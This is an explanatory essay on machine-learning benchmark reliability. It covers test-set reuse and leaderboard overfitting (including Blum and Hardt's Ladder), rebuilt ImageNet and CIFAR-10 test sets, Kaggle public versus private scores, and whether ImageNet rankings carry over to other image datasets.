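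In practice, researchers test a model, keep a change if the score goes up, and design the next model from there. The next model then depends on chance features of the test images, which Hardt and Recht point out invalidates the guarantee. One safe remedy, which requires a lot of data, is to split the test set and use a fresh part for each model. If $k$ models share $n$ images, each is tested on $n/k$ of them, and the margin is of the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 14 percentage points.

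Reusing the whole test set is no safer in the worst case. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that involves no learning. In a yes-or-no task with 4,000 hidden labels, an attacker submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. About half will score above 50 percent by luck, and these lists match 50.6 percent of the hidden labels on average. The attacker then takes the majority answer of these 500 or so lists for each example. Their small advantages add up, so the majority answers should match about 61 percent of the hidden labels, though they would be right only half the time on new data. The inflation in the score grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of hidden labels. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack against 4,000 leaderboard labels, the apparent accuracy climbed while accuracy on a separate 8,000 labels stayed near 50 percent.

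### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm protects a leaderboard by limiting what competitors can learn from it. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$ and starts with no best error, which counts as infinity. For each submission, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It computes the submission's error on the hidden test set.
2. It checks whether this error is lower than the published best by more than $\eta$.
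3. If so, it rounds the new error to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publishes it as the new best.
4. If not, it publishes the old best again.

If the step is one point and the best published error is 20 percent, submissions with 19.4 and 35 percent error both get the reply "20". A submission with 18.7 percent error gets "19". The voting attack mostly fails because nearly all the random lists get the same reply, so the attacker can't tell which ones did better by chance.

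The proof works by counting. The published error can fall by a full step only about $1/\eta$ times, so any history of replies consists of a few updates separated by long repetitions. There are relatively few such histories. If the competitor follows a fixed strategy, each history leads to exactly one next submission. One could therefore list, before drawing the test set, every model that the competitor might ever submit, and apply the union bound to the whole list. The resulting error in the published best score is of the order of

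$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

which barely grows with the number of submissions.

The guarantee is still loose at ImageNet's scale. For 50,000 images and 1,000 submissions, the formula in the proof gives a margin of roughly 10 points even with the best choice of step. A million submissions would widen the margin by only about two points, whereas $\sqrt{k/n}$ would exceed 100 percent. But models ranked next to each other on ImageNet often differ by less than one point, so the proof alone cannot justify their order.

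Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no preset step. It publishes a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the paired difference, which would be 0.14 points in the earlier example. On 1,785 real submissions to the photo-rating contest, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's system, which publishes every score.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

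In theory, reusing a test set can make its scores much less reliable, but only an experiment could show whether this had happened. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Training on CIFAR-10 takes little compute, so researchers had probably tuned their models to it even more heavily than to ImageNet.

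For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 new images from the same larger collection as the original and matched the mix of keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team labelled the images by the original instructions. For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk then judged the candidates in grids of 48, as they had for the original. The grids also contained original validation images, so the team could compare how often workers selected old and new pictures. For each class, the team then chose ten new images with a spread of selection frequencies similar to that of the original images, which gave 10,000 in all.

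Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order barely changed. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Original top-1 | New top-1 | Drop | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
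| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet (public version) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (pre-neural method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

The models that changed places had nearly equal scores to begin with. To find the cause of the drop, Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's old and new test error into three parts:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{old}} - \hat{R}_{\text{new}} = (\hat{R}_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}) + (R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new}}) + (R_{\text{new}} - \hat{R}_{\text{new}}).$$

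The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is large if researchers have fitted their designs to the old test images. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, which arises because the new images come from a slightly different population, perhaps a harder one. The last bracket is sampling error on the new images, at most about one point either way.

Recht and colleagues found that newer models' lead over older ones grew on fresh test sets. Each extra point on the original ImageNet test set came with 1.1 points on the new one. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet, for example, grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. For CIFAR-10, each extra point came with 1.7 points on the new set. Later models follow more rounds of tuning on the same images, so their adaptivity gap should be larger and their lead should have shrunk on the new images.

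This is good evidence against severe overfitting, but some growth in the gaps would appear on any harder test. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which every image has a difficulty $\tau$, every classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, accuracy is

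$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Raising $\mu$ lowers every score but leaves the order alone, because more skill means higher accuracy on any test set. It also moves the strong models further from 100 percent, where the same difference in skill makes a larger difference in accuracy. If the new ImageNet images had the same spread of difficulty as the old ones, AlexNet's drop would imply a score of 73.7 percent for PNASNet, and its actual score was 72.2. The missing 1.5 points could be mild overfitting or a wider spread of difficulty. They are in any case far too few to account for a drop of nearly 11. (Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, and it assumes that one number can sum up a classifier's skill.)

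Two other test sets that the team built from the same Flickr candidates give more direct evidence for the distribution gap. One used only images that at least 70 percent of the workers had selected, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points below the original instead of 11.8. The other used the ten most-selected images in each class, and average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original. The team had checked the labels in all three sets by hand. Choosing different correctly labelled photographs therefore moved the scores by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks newer than AlexNet that they tested.

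Workers selected the matched set's images slightly more often than the originals, 73 percent of the time against 71, so it remains unclear why the matched set was so much harder. Noise in the votes may partly explain it. Some images received only about ten votes, so a few ambiguous ones will look clear by chance, and matching on the votes includes them in the set.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

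Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave their ranking and the gaps between them intact. Detecting such inflation requires fresh data from exactly the same source, which Kaggle's contests supply. Kaggle splits each test set at random, shows competitors their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and reveals their scores on the private part only at the end. If competitors have overfitted to the public part, their private scores will be lower than their public ones.

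Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In the largest of these, with 35,247 submissions, public and private accuracy were almost identical. In most of the others, the two differed by less than two points on average, and either was equally likely to be higher.

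Five contests had larger gaps, all with unusual data. One was not split properly at random, another had recordings from seven people, and in the other three, the public or private part of the test set had 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test examples.

They found signs of mild overfitting. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, two of the four largest contests showed a gap of about one point between public and private scores, though in one of them the private scores were higher. Large gaps were also more common across the four contests than a simple model of chance predicts. But with test sets this big, even trivial differences are statistically detectable, and submissions built with the same software tend to deviate together.

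The results apply only partly to ImageNet. A Kaggle competitor knows that the private score decides the prize, and so has a reason not to pursue chance gains in the public score. ImageNet researchers after 2017 faced no such final test. The study also compared scores rather than ranks, although *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites it as evidence that public leaderboards predict the final order well. Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left ranks out because, when many submissions have nearly equal scores, chance can reorder them even without overfitting.

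### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation, given in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that the models are much alike, which can make comparisons between them more precise than their separate scores. If 1,000 models fixed in advance each disagree with a common reference model on only 2 percent of 50,000 images, a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points covers all the comparisons, while the separate scores need 1.0 points. Recht and colleagues add that researchers train nearly all their networks on the same images by similar methods and discard those that fit the training data badly, so the models that reach the test set may be a small selection of the possible ones. The voting attack, by contrast, submits arbitrary lists of answers. But nobody has counted how many distinct models the usual workflow can produce, and Kaggle's competitors used a wide variety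 of methods without overfitting much either.

The number of classes may also help. With 1,000 possible answers per picture, a slightly higher score reveals little about any one label. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a theoretical result from 2019 that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes. But this cannot be the main reason, because CIFAR-10 also remained reliable with only ten classes. Tuning is also not always harmless. The 2025 paper found that selecting on the validation score did no harm in about 60 percent of the automated searches over training settings that it covered, but did some harm in the rest.

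Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. Publishing encourages this habit, since a paper gets noticed for clearly beating the record, and other groups then build on that model. Small fluctuations in the scores of unremarkable models have little influence on what anyone tries next.

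This account fits the published record better than daily laboratory work. A group that tunes on the validation set sees the exact score of every experiment, including the many it never publishes, and can react to differences much smaller than any sensible step size. Having many groups makes the problem worse. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. The Ladder's guarantee also covers only the best score so far, whereas Recht and colleagues found that the order held throughout a ranking of more than 60 models.

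Hardt considers the question open. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and that the field got away with neglecting the theory mostly by luck.

The protection that comes from chasing a single record is weaker when a benchmark reports several scores. Three models might have errors of 10 and 90 percent, 40 and 40 percent, and 90 and 10 percent on two tasks. Each is the best under some weighting of the tasks, so each counts as a record, and each record reveals a little more about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that for a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as with the Ladder. They also prove that once the number of criteria grows like that logarithm, the test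 set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They generated random rules for assigning each question to one of two models, then combined the rules by vote. On HELM Lite, a collection of language tasks, the attacker made up to 32,768 submissions. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the combined score, the attacker ranked first on the reused questions without meriting first place on fresh ones in 0.8 percent of trials. This happened in 99.2 percent of trials when the leaderboard revealed the score on each task for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary model development, when nobody is trying to cheat.

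## Whether rankings hold on other image collections

Recht and colleagues' new test images came from the same kind of source as the originals, showed the same 1,000 classes and went through the same kind of human selection. The order of the models barely changed, but it could still change on pictures from a microscope or a wildlife camera, or with a different set of classes. Researchers have looked into this with three experiments that people often confuse:

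| Experiment | Training on the new data | What a preserved order is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Test a trained model on new images | None | The trained models themselves |
| Retrain an architecture from scratch | All weights, from random starting values | Architectures and training methods |
| Adapt a pretrained model to a new task | A new last layer, or all weights from their ImageNet values | Architectures together with what the networks learned from ImageNet |

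Model rankings have mostly stayed the same on new images, and they also held after retraining on a very different collection. When researchers adapt pretrained models to new tasks, the rankings hold well on photographs from the web but often poorly on images collected for a practical purpose.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They trained each model on images from one source, then measured its accuracy on held-out images from that source and on images of the same classes from a different source. The models did worse on the new source, but plotting one accuracy against the other usually gave a nearly straight line, so a model's accuracy on the original source closely predicted its accuracy on the new one.

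The line fits best when both accuracies are transformed by the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Like log-odds, it stretches the scale near 100 percent. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Trained on | Tested on | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
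| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same ten classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, or on more of the same data, moved it along the line and not off it. Miller and colleagues explain how such different models can share a line with a simplified case. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers from one of two classes, $y = 1$ or $y = -1$. The numbers are $y\mu$, where $\mu$ is a fixed pattern, plus normal noise of size $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

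$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

On the new data, the pattern shrinks or grows by a factor $\alpha$, the noise by a factor $\gamma$, and the pattern also moves a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha\, \theta \cdot \mu + \beta\, \theta \cdot \Delta}{\gamma \sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so the term with $\Delta$ nearly vanishes. What remains is

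$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\, \Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}),$$

with the same slope for every classifier. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 1, a classifier that was 95 percent accurate falls to 87.5 percent and one that was 80 percent accurate falls to 72.2. Both scores drop and the order stays.

The argument fails if the change in the data affects some models' weights more than others'. For example, noise of equal strength in every direction masks patterns that vary little from picture to picture, so models that rely on those patterns lose the most accuracy. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures.

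Tumour detection is a more worrying exception. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can make the two accuracies negatively correlated, so that models that do better on the old data tend to do worse on the new. The straight line is common, but nobody can yet predict which changes of data will preserve it.

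### LAIONet and the choice of typical pictures

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet using captions alone to choose the images. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, and kept an image if its caption contained the name of a class and was close in meaning to the class's dictionary definition. The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's classes.

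Networks trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet. They lost another 5 to 10 points when classes were weighted by how often they occur. Freiesleben and Zezulka nevertheless count LAIONet among the collections on which the ranking stayed stable.

The new pictures do not seem to be harder to recognise. The accuracy of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, differed by only about 2 points between the two collections, though CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet because it helped select the images. However, the pictures within a class are more varied in LAIONet, and the networks did worst in the classes where LAIONet is more varied than ImageNet.

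Shirali and Hardt trace the difference to how people chose the images. A worker who sees a candidate photograph of a husky can reject it because the dog is half hidden or the angle is odd, so the photographs that pass tend to look alike. A short caption such as "our husky at the lake" contains little information about pose or lighting, so choosing by caption keeps most of the natural variety. Recht and colleagues' three test sets support this account, because the sets whose images workers had selected less often were more like LAIONet. ImageNet accuracy therefore measures how well a network recognises fairly typical pictures of a class, and accuracy on untypical pictures is likely to be lower.

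### ImageNot and retraining from scratch

All the networks tested on LAIONet had been trained on ImageNet, so their ranking might reflect how well each had learned that dataset. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ruled this out by reusing only the architectures, not the trained networks. They asked whether researchers would have favoured the same architectures if they had spent the decade working on another dataset.

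ImageNot has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, taken from a larger LAION collection. The classes are largely unrelated nouns that do not appear in ImageNet, such as "cleats" and "batter". Images were selected by using a language model to compare their captions with class definitions. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to classify images by which of the two datasets they came from was 97 percent accurate.

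Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures on ImageNot, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s. They already knew how the architectures ranked on ImageNet, so they could have tuned each network, even unintentionally, until it ranked where they expected. They guarded against this by giving every architecture the same short list of settings to tune and the same budget. They widened the search only if a network failed to train at all.

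The nine architectures finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ran from about 40 percent for AlexNet to about 60 percent for EfficientNet V2, against 57 and 85 percent on ImageNet. The relative improvement also matched, since the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine, the correlation between the two sets of relative improvements was 0.99. (A correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when they show no linear trend.)

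This is the best evidence that ImageNet identified good architectures rather than just good fits to ImageNet. But Salaudeen and Hardt chose landmark designs that differ widely in accuracy, which makes their order easier to preserve. The top two, EfficientNet V2 and ConvNeXt, are nearly tied on ImageNet, so the exact match in their order may be partly luck. The pictures also come from the web, as ImageNet's do.

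Rankings also held, though less closely, in a comparison outside image recognition. *HARENA* (2026) ranks 16 neural architectures that recognise human activities from sensor data, using 29 datasets. The architectures' designers had reported no results on 14 of these datasets, so they could not have tuned their designs to those 14. The eight leading architectures also took the first eight places on the 14 datasets, but four of the 16 moved by at least three places.

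Salaudeen and Hardt took networks trained on ImageNet or ImageNot, kept their weights fixed and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10. The networks trained on ImageNet did notably better. Two datasets can therefore rank architectures identically even when networks trained on one adapt better to a new task, so adaptation needs to be tested separately.

### Better ImageNet networks on 12 web datasets

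Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6 to 80.8 percent. They applied each network to 12 other classification datasets, covering subjects such as foods, bird species, car models, textures and scenes. They then correlated the networks' ImageNet accuracy with their average accuracy on the 12 datasets, both in log-odds.

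| Use of the network | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fixed features: freeze the network and train a simple classifier on the output of its second-to-last layer | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning: continue training all the weights on the new task | 0.96 |
| From scratch: train the same architecture from random weights | 0.55 |

The overall correlation for training from scratch combines two different results, 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images and 0.29 on the seven smaller ones. An architecture that makes good use of a million images may have no advantage with 3,000 unless it is first trained on ImageNet.

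Kornblith and colleagues found the correlation of 0.99 only after they had retrained every network with the same recipe. When they first tested the networks that other groups had published, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant, because the training recipes differed. Some groups had used dropout, or label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in each label. Some had attached an extra classifier to a middle layer during training, or had left an adjustable scale out of a normalisation step. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, often for the better, but they made the fixed features worse on the other datasets by about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks.

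A leaderboard would therefore have ranked networks higher even though their features were much less useful on other datasets. The loss was much smaller after fine-tuning, which can adapt the features to the new task. On some datasets, pretraining on ImageNet helped little even with fine-tuning. The best network scored 93.3 percent on car models with pretraining and 92.7 percent without it, and 89.0 and 88.8 percent on aircraft.

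### Six datasets collected for a purpose

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found that all of the 12 datasets, like ImageNet, consist of pictures from the web. They therefore ran a new comparison on six datasets whose images were collected to be classified. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from about 57 to 83 percent, and tuned the settings extensively for each.

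Across all 19 networks, better ImageNet accuracy appeared to go with better results. Most of the trend came from the weakest networks, such as AlexNet. Among networks above 70 percent on ImageNet, it mostly disappeared:

| Task | Training images | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in wildlife-camera pictures | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
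| Proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma in pictures of skin | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The slope is the number of points gained on the new task, scored from 0 to 100, for each extra point on ImageNet. A 10-point gain on ImageNet corresponded to a gain of 2.9 points on the protein task and 0.1 on the eye disease task.

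A flat line could mean that progress on ImageNet doesn't help with the task, or that the networks have already reached the best possible score. The second explanation is quite likely for the satellite images, because every network above 60 percent on ImageNet scored over 98.5 percent on them. The slope of 0.00 there is therefore weak evidence about whether progress on ImageNet helps.

Four of the tasks came from Kaggle contests, where many competitors had tried to get the best score, so Fang and colleagues could use them to test for a ceiling. The eye disease task is scored by kappa, which is 1 for perfect grading and penalises a wrong grade more the further off it is. Fang and colleagues entered their own networks, with larger images, extra data and more random alterations of the training pictures. ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the much larger ResNet-152 scored 0.890. The winning entry, a combination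 of several networks, had scored 0.936. One network in that combination used the Inception-ResNet v2 architecture and scored 0.927 by itself, while Fang and colleagues' version scored 0.896. Scores well above the plateau were therefore possible, and the winner had reached them by training an existing architecture better.

The cassava contest supports the same conclusion. The winner's EfficientNet scored 89.5 percent, MobileNet, a small design meant for phones, scored 89.4, and a vision transformer scored 88.8. Combining the three gave 91.3 percent, so none of them alone had been close to the highest achievable score.

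The melanoma result depends on the scoring rule. The contest measured how well a network ranked cancerous images above harmless ones, and by that measure the slope was nearly flat. When Fang and colleagues scored the same networks by plain accuracy, the results followed ImageNet's order more closely.

### BioBench and the newest networks

The networks in Fang and colleagues' study date from 2022 or earlier. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) is a more recent comparison of 46 trained networks on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plants from dried specimens and telling individual beluga whales apart. Stevens froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its features.

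Stevens measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the networks rank on each measure and ignores the size of the gaps between them. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the overall BioBench score was 0.55 for all 46 networks and 0.42 for those above 75 percent on ImageNet. For the networks above 75 percent, it was below 0.25 on three individual tasks. Stevens concludes that ImageNet accuracy stops predicting performance on these tasks once networks pass 75 percent. That conclusion is too strong for BioBench as a whole, because the 95 percent interval around 0.42 runs from 0.15 to 0.65 and excludes zero.

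A rank correlation of 0.42 is still a poor guide for choosing a network. Stevens estimates that ImageNet ranks the wrong network higher in about 30 percent of pairs, but the formula behind this figure is for Kendall's tau, a different rank correlation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.42 implies that about 36 percent of pairs are ranked wrongly, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

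Some of the disagreement has little to do with ImageNet. On the plankton task, where random guessing scores 2.1 out of 100, the leading networks score between 2.1 and 4.2, so their order is mostly noise. Training data also matters. Stevens lists the best network from each of 11 families, and the five general-purpose ones that score above 75 percent on ImageNet rank in the same order on BioBench, except that two of them tie on ImageNet. BioCLIP 2, whose developers trained it on pictures of living things, doesn't fit this order. It scores only 80.0 percent on ImageNet but 41.7 on BioBench, level with a network that scores 86.7 percent on ImageNet. Stevens also acknowledges that testing frozen features understates what fine-tuning could achieve.

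### How a correlation near 1 vanishes among the leaders

Fang and colleagues and Stevens both found that the correlation weakened when they left out the weaker networks. Some weakening would occur even if the underlying relationship were the same for all networks. Here are seven invented models:

| Model | ImageNet | New task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 60% |
| D | 80% | 71% |
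| E | 81% | 69% |
| F | 82% | 69% |
| G | 83% | 71% |

The correlation is 0.99 across all seven models but exactly zero among D, E, F and G. The strong correlation comes from the 20 or 30 points that separate the early models from the late ones, and it doesn't help someone choose between the last four.

Suppose the score on the new task is $a + bx$ plus random variation of typical size $s_e$, where $x$ is ImageNet accuracy. If the models' ImageNet accuracies have a standard deviation of $s_x$, the correlation is

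$$r = \frac{b\, s_x}{\sqrt{b^2 s_x^2 + s_e^2}}.$$

With slope $b = 1$ and $s_e = 2$ points, a spread of 10 points on ImageNet gives a correlation of 0.98, and a spread of 1 point gives 0.45. A low correlation among the best models may therefore simply reflect how close their ImageNet scores are. A slope near zero suggests that further ImageNet gains have stopped helping, but a slope fitted to a few similar models is very uncertain.

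Two recent comparisons show this effect. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) tested four image networks as the vision component of a small and a large robot-control model. On one set of tasks, the rank correlation between the results for the two models was 0.8 because the poor networks performed poorly in both, but a different network came first in each. Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025), in *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, compared 11 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 81.1 and 84.5 percent. They used visual prompting, which leaves the network unchanged and learns a pattern to add to every picture and a mapping from ImageNet's classes to the new ones. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the average over eight tasks was 0.60. The network that ranked first on ImageNet came fifth on the eight tasks, and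 the one ranked third from the bottom came second.

How the networks are adapted can also change their ranking. Hergenröther and Orvieto found that, on a dataset of textures, a standard vision transformer came last of six networks with visual prompting but second with full fine-tuning. ConvNeXt fell from first with visual prompting to fifth with full fine-tuning.

### Which explanation fits the conflicting results

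Kornblith and colleagues found correlations near 1 and Fang and colleagues found almost none, a difference that a narrow range of accuracies cannot explain by itself. The 16 networks in the earlier study spanned only 9 points of ImageNet accuracy, while Fang and colleagues' networks above 70 percent spanned about 13. The earlier correlations were for averages over 12 datasets, which smooths out noise, and Fang and colleagues reported each dataset separately. But Fang and colleagues also repeated the test on CIFAR-10 alone, with their own networks and settings, and found a strong correlation. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the small number of classes in the practical datasets is probably not the reason either. The training sets in the two studies were also similar in size.

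The small number of networks limits what the later study can show about any one task. Even if all 19 had been above 70 percent, a measured correlation of 0.26 would be compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.6. The argument depends on the same pattern appearing on several tasks and on the room for improvement shown by the Kaggle results.

Fang and colleagues favour the explanation that web photographs differ from images collected for a purpose. Training a large enough network on enough of the web will cover most datasets taken from the web, but may never cover anything like the pictures from an eye clinic. Hergenröther and Orvieto's results fit this, although their study did not set out to test it. Six of their eight tasks use web pictures from the 12 earlier datasets, and ImageNet accuracy correlated positively with all six, at 0.31 to 0.73. The other two use satellite images and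 traffic signs filmed from a car, and both correlations were −0.23. With 11 networks, though, neither is clearly different from zero.

Visual similarity to ImageNet is a poor guide to whether the ranking will carry over. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet pictures, yet they had the steepest slope of the six practical tasks. Photographs of cassava leaves taken with a cheap camera look fairly ordinary, but their slope was almost flat. Fang and colleagues suggest that networks with more weights may help on tasks with much room for improvement. That would fit the protein task, but they also found that network size did not generally predict results on the practical datasets.

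Agreement between web datasets may also look better than it is. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) examined a standard comparison of 11 pretrained networks. One fixed order, mostly from larger to smaller, closely matched the results on six web datasets, with an average of 0.91 on a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top places. The comparison includes several sizes of the same two designs and two small networks meant for phones, which always ranked near the bottom. Predicting that a large ResNet will beat a small one is easy, and it does not help an engineer choose between different designs of the same size.

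The difference between architectures and trained features explains another part of the conflict. ImageNot shows that nine well-known architectures keep their order when each is trained on a million new pictures. Most practical datasets are far smaller, so users depend on features from pretraining, and Kornblith and colleagues showed that a training recipe can improve ImageNet accuracy while making those features worse. The evidence on architectures is also mixed. Fang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Tuggener and colleagues tested 500 convolutional designs on varied datasets, several of them not from the web. ImageNet accuracy predicted results poorly when networks were trained from scratch and better when they were fine-tuned. Beyond classification, *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) reports that ImageNet accuracy is not a reliable guide to which network works best as the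 vision component of a language model.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's conclusion that ImageNet rankings carry over to other image-classification benchmarks is therefore too broad. The collections they cite consist of web pictures, and a network with a large lead on ImageNet will probably lead on those too. On practical images, a large ImageNet lead still indicates that a modern network will do better than AlexNet, but a lead of a few points is little reason to choose one good network over another.

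The practical datasets do have something in common that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure. Fang and colleagues found that, for every practical task except the satellite images, a network's average result on the other tasks helped predict its result on that one, even after accounting for ImageNet accuracy. They suggest using the average over such tasks as a benchmark.

A benchmark of this kind might not need many datasets. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) found that, for programs that classify time series such as sensor readings, the ranking on five well-chosen datasets had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on 112. For recommender systems, which suggest films or products, choosing datasets carefully was hardly better than picking them at random.

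## What an image classifier learns, and what it discards

Performance on Fang and colleagues' practical datasets depended on something that ImageNet accuracy does not measure. This is partly because training rewards any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the object, and gives no reward for information that isn't needed to predict the label.

### A grass detector in the field and on the beach

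Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of cow and camel photographs. Ninety-five percent of the cow photographs show grass and 5 percent show sand, and the shares are reversed for camels. A model that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass and "camel" otherwise gets 95 percent right on a test set from the same source, but it mislabels every cow photographed on a beach.

The classifier could also use a second feature, the animal's outline, which gives the right answer 90 percent of the time regardless of the background. A model that used only the outline would score 90 percent and rank below the grass detector, which scores 95 percent on the benchmark. The best way to combine two independent clues is to add their log-odds. Grass contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and the outline contributes ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, so the background outweighs the outline when they disagree. A cow on a beach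 gets a probability of only 0.32 of being a cow, even if its outline is plainly a cow's. If the outline feature improves until it is right 98 percent of the time, its contribution rises to 3.89, which outweighs the background, and the model gets 98 percent of the beach cows right. A classifier's reliance on a shortcut can therefore fade as the better feature improves.

The grass shortcut also slows the learning of the outline, which is the better feature. Each cow photograph pushes the cow score up by 1 minus the predicted probability. At the start, the model gives every cow a probability of 0.5, so the push is 0.5. Once it has learned the grass rule, it gives cows on grass 0.95 and cows on sand 0.05. Since 95% of the cows are on grass, the average push left for learning the outline is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095, less than a fifth of its starting value.

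The training loss does not favour keeping information that is not needed to predict the label. If two networks give every picture the same probabilities, their losses are identical, although one of them may also record where a cow is standing. Common training recipes even work against recording position, because random cropping and mirroring move or flip the cow without changing the label. This favours features that do not change with the cow's position.

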